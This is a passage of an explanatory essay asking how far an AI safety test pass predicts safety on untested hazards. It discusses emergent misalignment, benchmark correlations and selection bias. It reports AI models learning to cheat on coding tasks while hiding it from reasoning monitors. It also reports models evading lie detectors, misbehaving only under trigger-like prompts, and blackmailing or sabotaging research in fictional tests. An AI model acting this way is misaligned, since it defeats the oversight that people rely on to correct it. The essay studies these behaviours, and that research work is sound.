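Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad examples, then strengthened and weakened each one to see whether it affected behaviour. Ten stood out, and the most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made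 the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from a vast body of text in the first stage of training. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes it more likely to imitate characters who give bad advice, and these characters have other bad habits too. Owain Evans, a member of the team that discovered emergent misalignment, makes a similar argument in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He says an assistant that is honest and kind about everything except Python code would be a very strange character, with no example in the training text, and that a model more easily arrives at a generally bad character.

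The explanation has held up in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of a model's answers misaligned. When the team searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

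These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change with it. They also show more than one cause. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm did reduce its accuracy. A test that ruled out the toxic persona would therefore give some reassurance that a model won't recommend illegal acts, but little that it won't give false answers.

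### Whether good behaviour spreads too

A pass can reassure people about untested hazards only if good behaviour generalises too. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers to their test prompts were misaligned. But GPT-4o had behaved well before the experiment, so the health advice may have restored its earlier behaviour more than it taught the model something new.

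Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They began with Mistral 7B, a small model that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained versions of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good answers to one kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. They removed harassment examples that involved weapons and illegal-act examples that involved misinformation, so they could test the models on those subjects. On a general test, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points even for the least successful version, and all the versions improved on the subjects removed from their training.

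This is the most direct evidence that good behaviour in one area can lead to good behaviour in another. But it comes from a small model with a lot of room to improve, and the model may have improved partly by learning to refuse anything that looked harmful. Most versions also picked up something more specific, the ethical outlook behind their training examples. For example, those trained on answers that judged acts by their consequences became more likely to endorse utilitarian statements.

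The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about passes, because two models with the same score on familiar hazards may differ on unfamiliar ones. The versions based on consequences and on moral rules were equally safe after training on a wide range of harmful requests, but the version based on consequences was safer after training on harassment alone.

Evans expects good behaviour to spread much as bad behaviour does, but he doubts this will be as useful in practice. Developers want a particular kind of good behaviour, and with so many users they need it to be extremely reliable.

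### From a fault that spreads to a pass that reassures

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers put a fault into a model and watched it spread. Someone relying on a pass has to work backward from the test result to whether the model has other faults, so they need to know how often a model that poses hazard B would still pass a test for hazard A.

Suppose that a share s of the models that are dangerous on B owe the fault to a cause that also affects A, and that the test for A detects this cause with probability d. If the remaining dangerous models pass as often as safe ones do, then

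likelihood ratio for B = 1 / (1 − s × d)

The table applies this to the imaginary models, 80% of which are safe from B before the test.

| Share of dangerous models with the shared cause (s) | Ratio if the test always detects it | Safe after a pass | Ratio if the test detects it half the time | Safe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 82% | 1.05 | 81% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 89% | 1.33 | 84% |
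| 90% | 10.00 | 98% | 1.82 | 88% |

Emergent misalignment shows that s can be high among models deliberately trained on bad examples. It does not establish the value of s for released models, whose faults also have other causes. GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, for example, seems to have come partly from training on users' ratings. Correlations between scores across released models estimate s more directly. Breeders use genetic correlations in a similar way, to predict how selecting for one trait will change another.

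The value of d depends on the test, and narrow tests can miss a lot. Domingues and colleagues gave their 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions that researchers usually use to detect emergent misalignment. The scores tracked the average shift across all eight behaviours well (rank correlation 0.84), so a short test can show roughly how far a model has moved overall, but it is much worse at showing which behaviours have changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on wrong answers to maths problems scored zero on average, yet their average shift in deception was 0.31. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the spread of misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

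Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but was more deceptive than before and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in it, which suggests that checking directly for the shared cause can reveal a problem that a behavioural test misses.

Some altered models misbehave only under particular conditions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful training data with good data, or trained on good data afterwards, and the resulting models did well on the usual questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the harmful data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was one-fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompts for the same questions resembled the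 harmful data. With such a model, d is close to zero for any test that doesn't reproduce the conditions. A direct test for hazard B has the same problem, so this is a reason to trust both kinds of pass less and doesn't favour the strict view.

In the earlier example, a firm has two models, and only one has passed a test for deception. The firm should still prefer that model, but it should not expect to learn much from the pass about hazards it has not tested. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, shifts in deception tracked the average shift less closely than shifts in any other behaviour except help with weapons. Shifts in hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), abusive content and discrimination tracked it most closely. If the same pattern holds in released models, the firm would learn more about untested hazards from a pass on one of those three.

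## The view that a pass is worth less when models are trained to get it

In the example of the hundred models, the developer tested existing models without changing them. Real developers often respond to a bad score by training the model further, sometimes on examples much like the test. On the third view, a good score after such training is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have learned little more than how to pass the test.

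### Discarding models or correcting them

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells an example that Matt MacDermott used to make the argument in March 2025. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that pursues the aims its developer intended, but only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its weights to pass while staying misaligned.

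Suppose the developer trains a model, tests it once at the end and, if it fails, discards it and starts again with another idea. Suppose also that 10 of every 100 models trained this way are aligned, and that 9 of those pass. If 9 of the 90 misaligned models also pass, half of the passing models are aligned. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds of alignment from 1:9 to 1:1. Only 18 models in 100 pass, so the developer has to train about 5.6 models, on average, for each pass.

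If the developer instead penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test, each weight update pushes the model towards passing. The smallest change that makes a misaligned model pass leaves its aims intact. Almost every model, aligned or not, therefore ends up passing, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% is MacDermott's guess about what training would do. The 10% would be higher if the penalty also made some models aligned.

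MacDermott compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker who will receive a million pounds. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so the first person to claim the prize may have looked up the translation.

Bob's mistake is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Car makers who design to a particular crash test run the same risk. MacDermott argues that the damage depends on how people aim. Alice also wants someone who passes, but her search gives no one a reason or a chance to fake it.

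Selection still achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. In MacDermott's example, 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, so a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%. Passing seven independent tests of that quality would multiply the odds by 128 and raise the chance to 56%. But tests that rely on similar signs tend to be wrong about the same models, so seven real tests would probably add much less.

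### When every idea fails for the same reason

The calculation assumes that each training idea has a separate chance of working. Critics reply that the ideas come from one community of researchers, who use similar methods and data, so the ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Each failed test is then evidence against all the ideas and divides the odds of alignment by 9.

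| First model to pass | Chance it is aligned if ideas work independently | Chance it is aligned if all ideas work or none does |
|---|---|---|
| First model trained | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 1.2% |

In the extreme case, some model will eventually pass whether or not the ideas work. Someone who hears only that a model passed, and not how many failed before it, should therefore still put the chance of alignment at 10%.

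MacDermott accepts that selection helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but he doubts that every idea would work even if alignment were easy. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that selection is useless, but it doesn't bring the figure back to 50%, because the truth probably lies between the two columns. A developer that reports a pass should also report how many models it discarded first.

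Cost is a more practical difficulty. In MacDermott's example, a developer that can afford only two training runs has a 67% chance of getting no pass. If neither run produces a pass, it would have to release a model that failed, train one to pass, or stop.

### Tests that may do more good in training

Training against a test can also make more of the models aligned. Bayes' rule still gives the odds that a model is aligned after a pass, but the method of training affects both the base rate and the likelihood ratio. If training against the test reduces the likelihood ratio to 1, it has to raise the share of aligned models above 50% to do better than using the test only for selection. If the ratio falls only to 3, a share above 25% is enough. The better use of a test therefore depends on how much training against it improves the models and how much it weakens the test.

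Training models to pass a test might improve them most if the developer does it early, while they are still too weak to fake a good result. If the models keep the good habits they learn at that stage, they could end up more aligned, even though the test no longer reveals much. But a later pass on the same test can't confirm that they kept those habits.

Developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that the leading methods reward a model for answers that a person or another AI model rates highly, and that these ratings can be wrong. It recommends training on some measures and keeping others for testing, preferably ones that make different mistakes. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also argues that training against detectors of misalignment can be useful, and more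 so when the detector is harder to fool.

In experiments, training a model against a test has sometimes made it behave better and sometimes taught it to evade the test. OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed cheating. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), researchers at FAR, an AI safety organisation, used a detector that reads a model's internal activity to help decide which answers to reward. Some models became honest and others learned to lie undetected, depending on the accuracy of the detector, the training method and how closely training kept the model to its original behaviour. In an Anthropic experiment, a model learned to get past either of two monitors when trained against that monitor alone, but its reasoning did not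 help it get past both together.

These results are evidence against the assumption that training against a test always ruins it. They also show that a developer can't tell from the training score alone whether a model is honest or evasive, because both kinds score well. None of the three experiments settles how selection with the same detectors would have compared with training, so MacDermott's contrast still rests largely on his argument.

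### Why the best score is usually too good

In practice, developers rarely select models as blindly as MacDermott's example requires. They use earlier models' scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the best score they can get, not just the first one above a threshold. MacDermott concedes this but thinks the process still involves a good deal of trial and error and spoils a test much less than direct training does. However, the process also introduces its own bias.

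In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the bias that comes from picking the best of several estimates. Any model's score on a limited number of prompts is partly luck. The model with the best score tends to be lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its quality.

Suppose three models each give a harmful answer to 10% of prompts, and a developer tests each on 100 prompts. Chance alone will spread the measured rates around 10% with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the three rates will be on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true rate, so the best-scoring model will appear to have a harm rate of about 7.5%. With 16 such models, the lowest rate will average about 5%. With 30, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, the gap reaches about two standard deviations, which here would make the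 best-scoring model's rate look like 4% even though its true rate is still 10%.

A fixed threshold has the same weakness. If the developer counts seven or fewer harmful answers as a pass, each of these models has a 21% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 50% with three models and over 97% with 16.

The bias shrinks as the models' true harm rates move further apart. If the three rates are 3 points apart and the noise is the same as before, the winner's score understates its true harm rate by 1.6 points on average, and the developer picks the safest model 73% of the time. With gaps of 6 points, the average error falls to 0.6 points and the developer picks correctly 92% of the time. These calculations use figures from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper.

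The developer is still right to choose the model with the best score if it has no other information and the tests are equally noisy. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the mistake is taking the winner's score at face value. Smith and Winkler propose moving each score towards what the developer expected before the test, by an amount that depends on the noise. Suppose true harm rates average 10% and vary between models as much as scores vary through luck. The best estimate for a model that scored 5% is then 7.5%, halfway between its score and the average.

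For large tests, the bias is often modest. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 14 rankings of language models on skills such as programming and customer service. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score. Across the 14 rankings, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions secret does not remove the bias, because the bias comes from the limited number of questions rather than from cheating.

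Even a small bias can change which model appears to be best. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, with a median increase of 0.8 points, which is less than the estimated effect of luck. That benchmark tests skill, and a safety test with fewer prompts could have a larger error.

The bias also grows when a developer keeps reusing the same small test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions or bank queries and solving maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers' program kept the best if it scored higher than the current version. This process lay between selection and training, because each round started from the version kept in the previous round but the models' weights never changed.

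With only 16 questions for choosing between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task, so bad changes had many chances to score well on a small test. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias from the reported gain by scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions never used for selection, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

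MacDermott's broad distinction still holds given these results, although repeated selection can mislead a developer badly if the test is small. That error falls as the test grows, but adding more prompts of the same kind would do little about a model that has learned to recognise such prompts and behave well on them.

### What happens to the untested hazards

Because selection changes no model, each candidate keeps whatever untested faults it had. How the chosen model compares with the rest on an untested hazard B therefore depends on how scores on the test for hazard A correlate with safety from B. If the relation is roughly a straight line,

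expected advantage on B = correlation × advantage on A

with both advantages in standard deviations above the average model.

The best of 16 models on A has an expected advantage of 1.77 standard deviations on A. If the correlation between A and B is 0.5, its expected advantage on B is 0.89, enough to put the model ahead of about 81% of models. With a correlation of 0.1, the advantage is 0.18 and the model is ahead of about 57%, barely better than a random choice. With a correlation of −0.2, selecting for A would be harmful, and the chosen model would be ahead of only 36% on B.

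Training doesn't have such a predictable effect on the untested hazards, because it produces a model that was not among the candidates. A correlation measured across existing models may not hold for the new one. The new model could improve on A and stay the same on B, or it could get much better or much worse on B.

Anthropic found a case in which training for a test hardly improved a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these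 examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on broader measures that the team had kept out of training.

The team then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they improved the test score just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on the broader measures. The two kinds of training would have seemed equally successful if the team had looked only at the test scenarios.

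Released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, without that training, scored 0% on the scenarios. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training against the test, but it does show that models with almost identical passing results can behave very differently elsewhere.

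An experiment at OpenAI had a more encouraging result. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. The conversations covered 12 subjects, including health, law and engineering. The researchers compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

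The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not trained it on, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. When the researchers limited the special conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. Training can therefore reduce hazards far from its subject, but the three declines are a reason to check whether it also does harm.

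The two companies used different models and tests, but the breadth of the training data may explain much of the difference between their results. Anthropic's first attempt repeated one kind of scenario with one right choice, which a model could learn as a narrow rule. OpenAI's conversations required the model to show the same traits in many settings, and Anthropic's advice conversations required it to reason about why an action was wrong. If this explanation is right, a pass loses most of its value as evidence about other hazards when a developer gets it by training the model on close copies of the test.

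An outsider can't tell from a score which kind of training produced it, and the developer may not know either. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can unintentionally train on measures they meant to keep out of training, and that their own tests can then mislead them. It adds that training on scenarios like those in a test may increase a model's test awareness. Kutasov and colleagues name two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its test. Buyers need that information to judge how far a near-zero score applies outside those scenarios.

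## Do safety scores agree with one another across models?

The main evidence for shared causes is emergent misalignment, which researchers observed in models they had deliberately altered. Safety scores from ordinary released models are more direct evidence of what passing a test shows, and several teams compared such scores in 2026. The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the pair of tests.

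### Four tests of AI agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether one safety score can substitute for another when a developer chooses a model to work as an agent. Using the official code and scoring rules, they ran four tests on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025.

The tests measure different behaviours. AgentHarm tests whether a model with software tools will carry out harmful multi-step tasks when asked. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which records of other agents' actions are unsafe. The audit has AgentDojo scores for only five models, so its main comparison covers the 18 models with scores on all three of the other tests.

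The three tests ranked those models differently. For each pair of tests, the table gives the rank correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than their exact scores. The last column shows how much the correlation changes when each developer's models are left out in turn.

| Pair of tests | Models | Rank correlation | Range with one developer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
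| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The audit also reports a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. This figure probably includes two tests of general knowledge, since they are among the five measures in the accompanying analysis. The median correlation for the three pairs of safety benchmarks alone is 0.02.

Wang and colleagues split each test's questions into halves and found that the two halves ranked the models in nearly the same order, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain why the tests disagree. Each of the three tests seems to measure something different, and to measure it consistently. Wang and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, since the tests were never meant to be interchangeable.

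The audit also shows that a small sample can easily mislead. Among the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing to do harm. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The strongest correlation in the audit is between AgentHarm and a test outside the original four. That test puts forbidden requests to a model inside three published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Across 19 models, the correlation was +0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result supports expecting a model that passes one compliance test to pass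 another, but gives little reason to expect it to pass a test of a different behaviour.

### Choosing an agent by one score

A firm that wants an agent to read its email might pick the model with the best AgentHarm score. Of the 18 models, that is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with a safety score of 0.89 out of 1. On InjecAgent it scores 0.32, the second worst, while a model picked at random would average 0.72. The firm would have chosen a model that resists harmful requests from its staff but often obeys instructions a stranger has hidden in a message.

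The two sets of scores also disagree across the wider group of models. The six models with the best AgentHarm scores average 0.63 on InjecAgent, while the six with the worst average 0.68. A firm that ran both tests could choose a model that scores well on both, such as OpenAI's o3-mini (0.77 on AgentHarm and 0.87 on InjecAgent) or Amazon's Nova-Lite (0.76 and 0.88).

Low ability may explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's good result on AgentHarm. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task a model completes, and the safety score is 1 minus that share, so a model that tries to commit fraud and fails scores as well as one that refuses. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer to only 116 of the 300 items, and its safety score of 0.32 covers only those. Counting every invalid answer as safe would raise the score to 0.74 and rank the model sixth from the bottom, while counting them all as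 successful attacks would lower it to 0.12 and rank the model last.

A less capable model can still score poorly on AgentHarm. Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B on a test of scientific knowledge and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues also had another model judge how often each agent refused. The refusal rate had a correlation of 0.69 with AgentHarm safety, so much of the score seems to reflect refusal.

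The problem is worse among very small models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) evaluated 26 of them on five collections of tests. Many answers were irrelevant or made no sense, and the usual scoring rule gives such answers half a point, midway between harmful and safe. On one collection, the smaller versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored as safer than the larger ones. Model rankings also changed substantially when the team scored the ambiguous answers differently.

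A scoring rule can even reward a model that makes no distinction at all. R-Judge's headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction u of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2u / (1 + u)

In R-Judge, u is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. A buyer who set the pass mark at 0.65 would accept the program and reject all five models.

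### From a correlation to a risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much a pass on test A reduces the risk from hazard B. Suppose a share p of models pass A and a share q are safe on B. Let r be the correlation between passing A and being safe on B, calculated as in the example of the hundred models. By the definition of correlation, the share of models that both pass A and are safe on B is

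pq + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

Dividing by p gives the chance that a model which passed A is safe on B. If p and q are both 80%, the result is simply

chance of safety on B after a pass = 80% + 20% × r

The remaining risk is 20% × (1 − r), so with these rates r is the fraction of the risk that a pass removes.

| Correlation used for r | Safe on B after a pass | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
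| 0.02, the median of the three safety pairs | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.22, the median the audit reports | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| 0.72, AgentHarm and the jailbreak test | 94.4% | 5.6% |

The audit's figures serve only as an illustration here, because they measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the models, while r measures how closely passing is associated with being safe. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve and the best 80% counted as passing or safe, rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.72 would correspond to r values of about 0.12 and 0.49. The chance of safety after a pass would then be 82% or 90%. The audit's −0.33 could not be a value of r, because r cannot fall below −0.25 at these rates. A good score on a test of B also does not guarantee that a model is safe from B.

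The general formula also shows why passing an easy test is weaker evidence of safety. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on a set of hostile prompts Anthropic collected. With a pass mark of 0.95, 87% of models would pass. If r were 0.22, a pass would raise the chance that a model is safe on B from 80% to 83.4%.

### Larger panels and the labels on tests

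The audit's 18 models are too few to give a precise correlation between any two tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between eight safety tests, based on the 134 of its 192 models that had complete scores. The correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a similar collection of harmful requests, was 0.89. Using that value as r in the release example would raise the chance of safety from 80% to 97.8%.

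In the same panel, however, scores on both collections were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model that reliably refuses to discuss poisons is therefore more likely than most to turn away a parent whose child has swallowed something. If the untested hazard is a failure to help, a pass on a refusal test has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it is a reason for concern.

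The team also looked for a smaller number of underlying traits that could explain the eight scores. The traits behind refusal and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so whether a model refuses harmful requests is almost no help in predicting whether it repeats common falsehoods. A single trait explained 47% of the variation between models, compared with the 77.5% that Domingues and colleagues found among models they had retrained. The two studies used different tests, so the figures are only loosely comparable. But the lower figure would make sense if released models differ for many separate reasons, whereas retraining on bad examples shifts many behaviours at once. The 47% may also overstate how much the safety scores have in common, because five of the eight tests were built to measure refusal.

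Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) grouped 56 tests, 39 of them about safety, by what each is meant to measure, and compared how the tests in each group ranked 53 models. Among tests of refusal, of bias and of the ability to spot unsafe content, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

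This result complicates both the strict view and the opposing one. If two tests with the same label rank models differently, passing one may not show that a model is safe even from the hazard the test is named after. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean a test is bad, because something like bias may consist of several separate behaviours.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, has a misleading label. Models' accuracy on it tracked their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other bias tests. One question describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not say. A prejudiced model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons carelessly. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a model.

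Two tests also agreed more if they had the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, and format predicted agreement better than the concept the tests were meant to measure. Some of the high correlations between refusal tests may therefore come from similar grading. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI models graded both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. Replacing the AgentHarm score with the refusal rate judged by a Google model lowered the correlation between the two tests only from 0.72 to 0.67, so the choice of grader probably explains little of that result.

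### Agreement that comes from general ability

Two safety tests can also agree because more capable models score higher on both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models from an earlier generation, then compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. Many of the safety scores largely tracked capability. Researchers used one of the tests, MT-Bench, as a measure of alignment because it rates how well a model's replies suit human preferences. Its correlation with capability was 0.79, close to the 0.82 correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams. The team used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

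Agreement of this kind extends to only some hazards. A more capable model may be less likely to give a wrong drug dose by mistake, so a pass that reflects ability is some reassurance about accidents, but not about hazards that become more serious as ability grows, such as help with a cyberattack.

Newer results do not show a consistent relation between capability and safety. Wang and colleagues compared models' general knowledge with their tendency to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models, meaning that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, but it weakened to −0.16 when the team expanded the set to 40 models, many of them newer. The correlation between general knowledge and jailbreak resistance rose from +0.08 among 21 models to +0.34 among 41. These estimates are uncertain enough that the underlying relations may not have changed.

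### Newer models and shared developers

Most of the models in the audit are old by late-2026 standards, and the team did not run its newer models on the three tests in which models use tools to take actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target.

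Overall agreement among the tests, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the tests rank the models identically. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the tests agreed slightly less than expected by chance, though the difference is well within what chance can produce. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench, but every attack on it in AgentDojo succeeded.

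This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it first appears. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test could hardly rank them. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded every time against three of the strongest models. Li and colleagues interpret this as real vulnerability because four of the test's five simulated workplaces ranked the models consistently. But an error affecting every workplace in the same way would also produce consistent rankings, so the result needs independent replication.

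Comparing scores across models is also harder when some models share a developer. Three of the five worst InjecAgent scores in the audit belong to Meta's Llama models, which were probably trained similarly, so they provide less evidence than three independent observations would. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in jailbreak resistance.

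Suppose scores on two hazards are correlated only because some companies are more careful than others. A buyer choosing between companies could then learn something about one hazard from a pass on the other, but a company choosing among its own models could not, because it takes much the same care with all of them.

### What study would settle the question

The first way to improve the estimate would be to test more models. With 18 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.22 means the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.6, a range that includes both the strict view and its opposite. With 134 models, the range is roughly 0.05 to 0.38. Narrowing it to about 0.1 on either side would require roughly 350 independent models, and more if many of them share a developer.

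A good study would give every model at least two tests of each hazard, in different formats, so that researchers could tell whether scores agree because the tests cover the same hazard or because they share a format. It would record failed attempts at harm separately from refusals, and compare models from the same developer as well as models from different developers. It would also identify models trained on material resembling the tests, so that researchers could analyse them separately.

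The researchers could then treat each hazard in turn as if nobody had a test for it. They would predict which models are safe from it using only their results on the other hazards, and check the predictions against the results they had set aside. This would directly measure how much a pass improves predictions about other hazards. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so others could begin this analysis now for tests that consist of a single question and answer, but studying agents would require new data.

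Even this study could cover only hazards that somebody has thought to test. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% cover only known risks, using prompts fixed in advance. Only two were designed to find risks nobody had anticipated. A correlation among familiar hazards may not hold for an unfamiliar one. To find out, researchers would also need to record new kinds of harm as they appear in use and check whether the models that caused them had scored worse on the older tests.

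## Screening for one trait in embryos, livestock, medicines, blood and cars

People in other fields were choosing things by a single test long before AI developers were, and in several of those fields researchers later found out what had happened to the untested traits. Some got worse, some improved and some did not change, and the researchers could usually work out why.

### Embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, often have several embryos and must choose which one to implant. Some companies help them choose by calculating polygenic scores. Most human traits depend on a great many small differences in DNA, called variants, and a polygenic score adds up their estimated effects:

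score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each b is the estimated effect of one copy. Researchers estimate these effects from the DNA and known traits of many adults.

A score can be a poor guide even to the trait it predicts. Turley, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos*, calculated what would happen if parents of European ancestry chose, from ten embryos, the one with the highest score for educational attainment. On average, the child would get 0.53 more years of schooling than one from an embryo picked at random, but the actual difference could easily be anywhere from 3.2 years less to 4.2 years more. For parents of African ancestry, the average gain was only 0.23 years, because most of the research behind the scores used people of European descent.

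A comparison of ten adults from different families would have suggested a gain of 1.55 years. Embryos from the same parents differ less. They would also grow up in the same home, so the tendency of people with high scores to have educated parents can't add to the gain. Like the test prompts in Kaur's paper, the adults in the research are a different population from the one people apply the result to.

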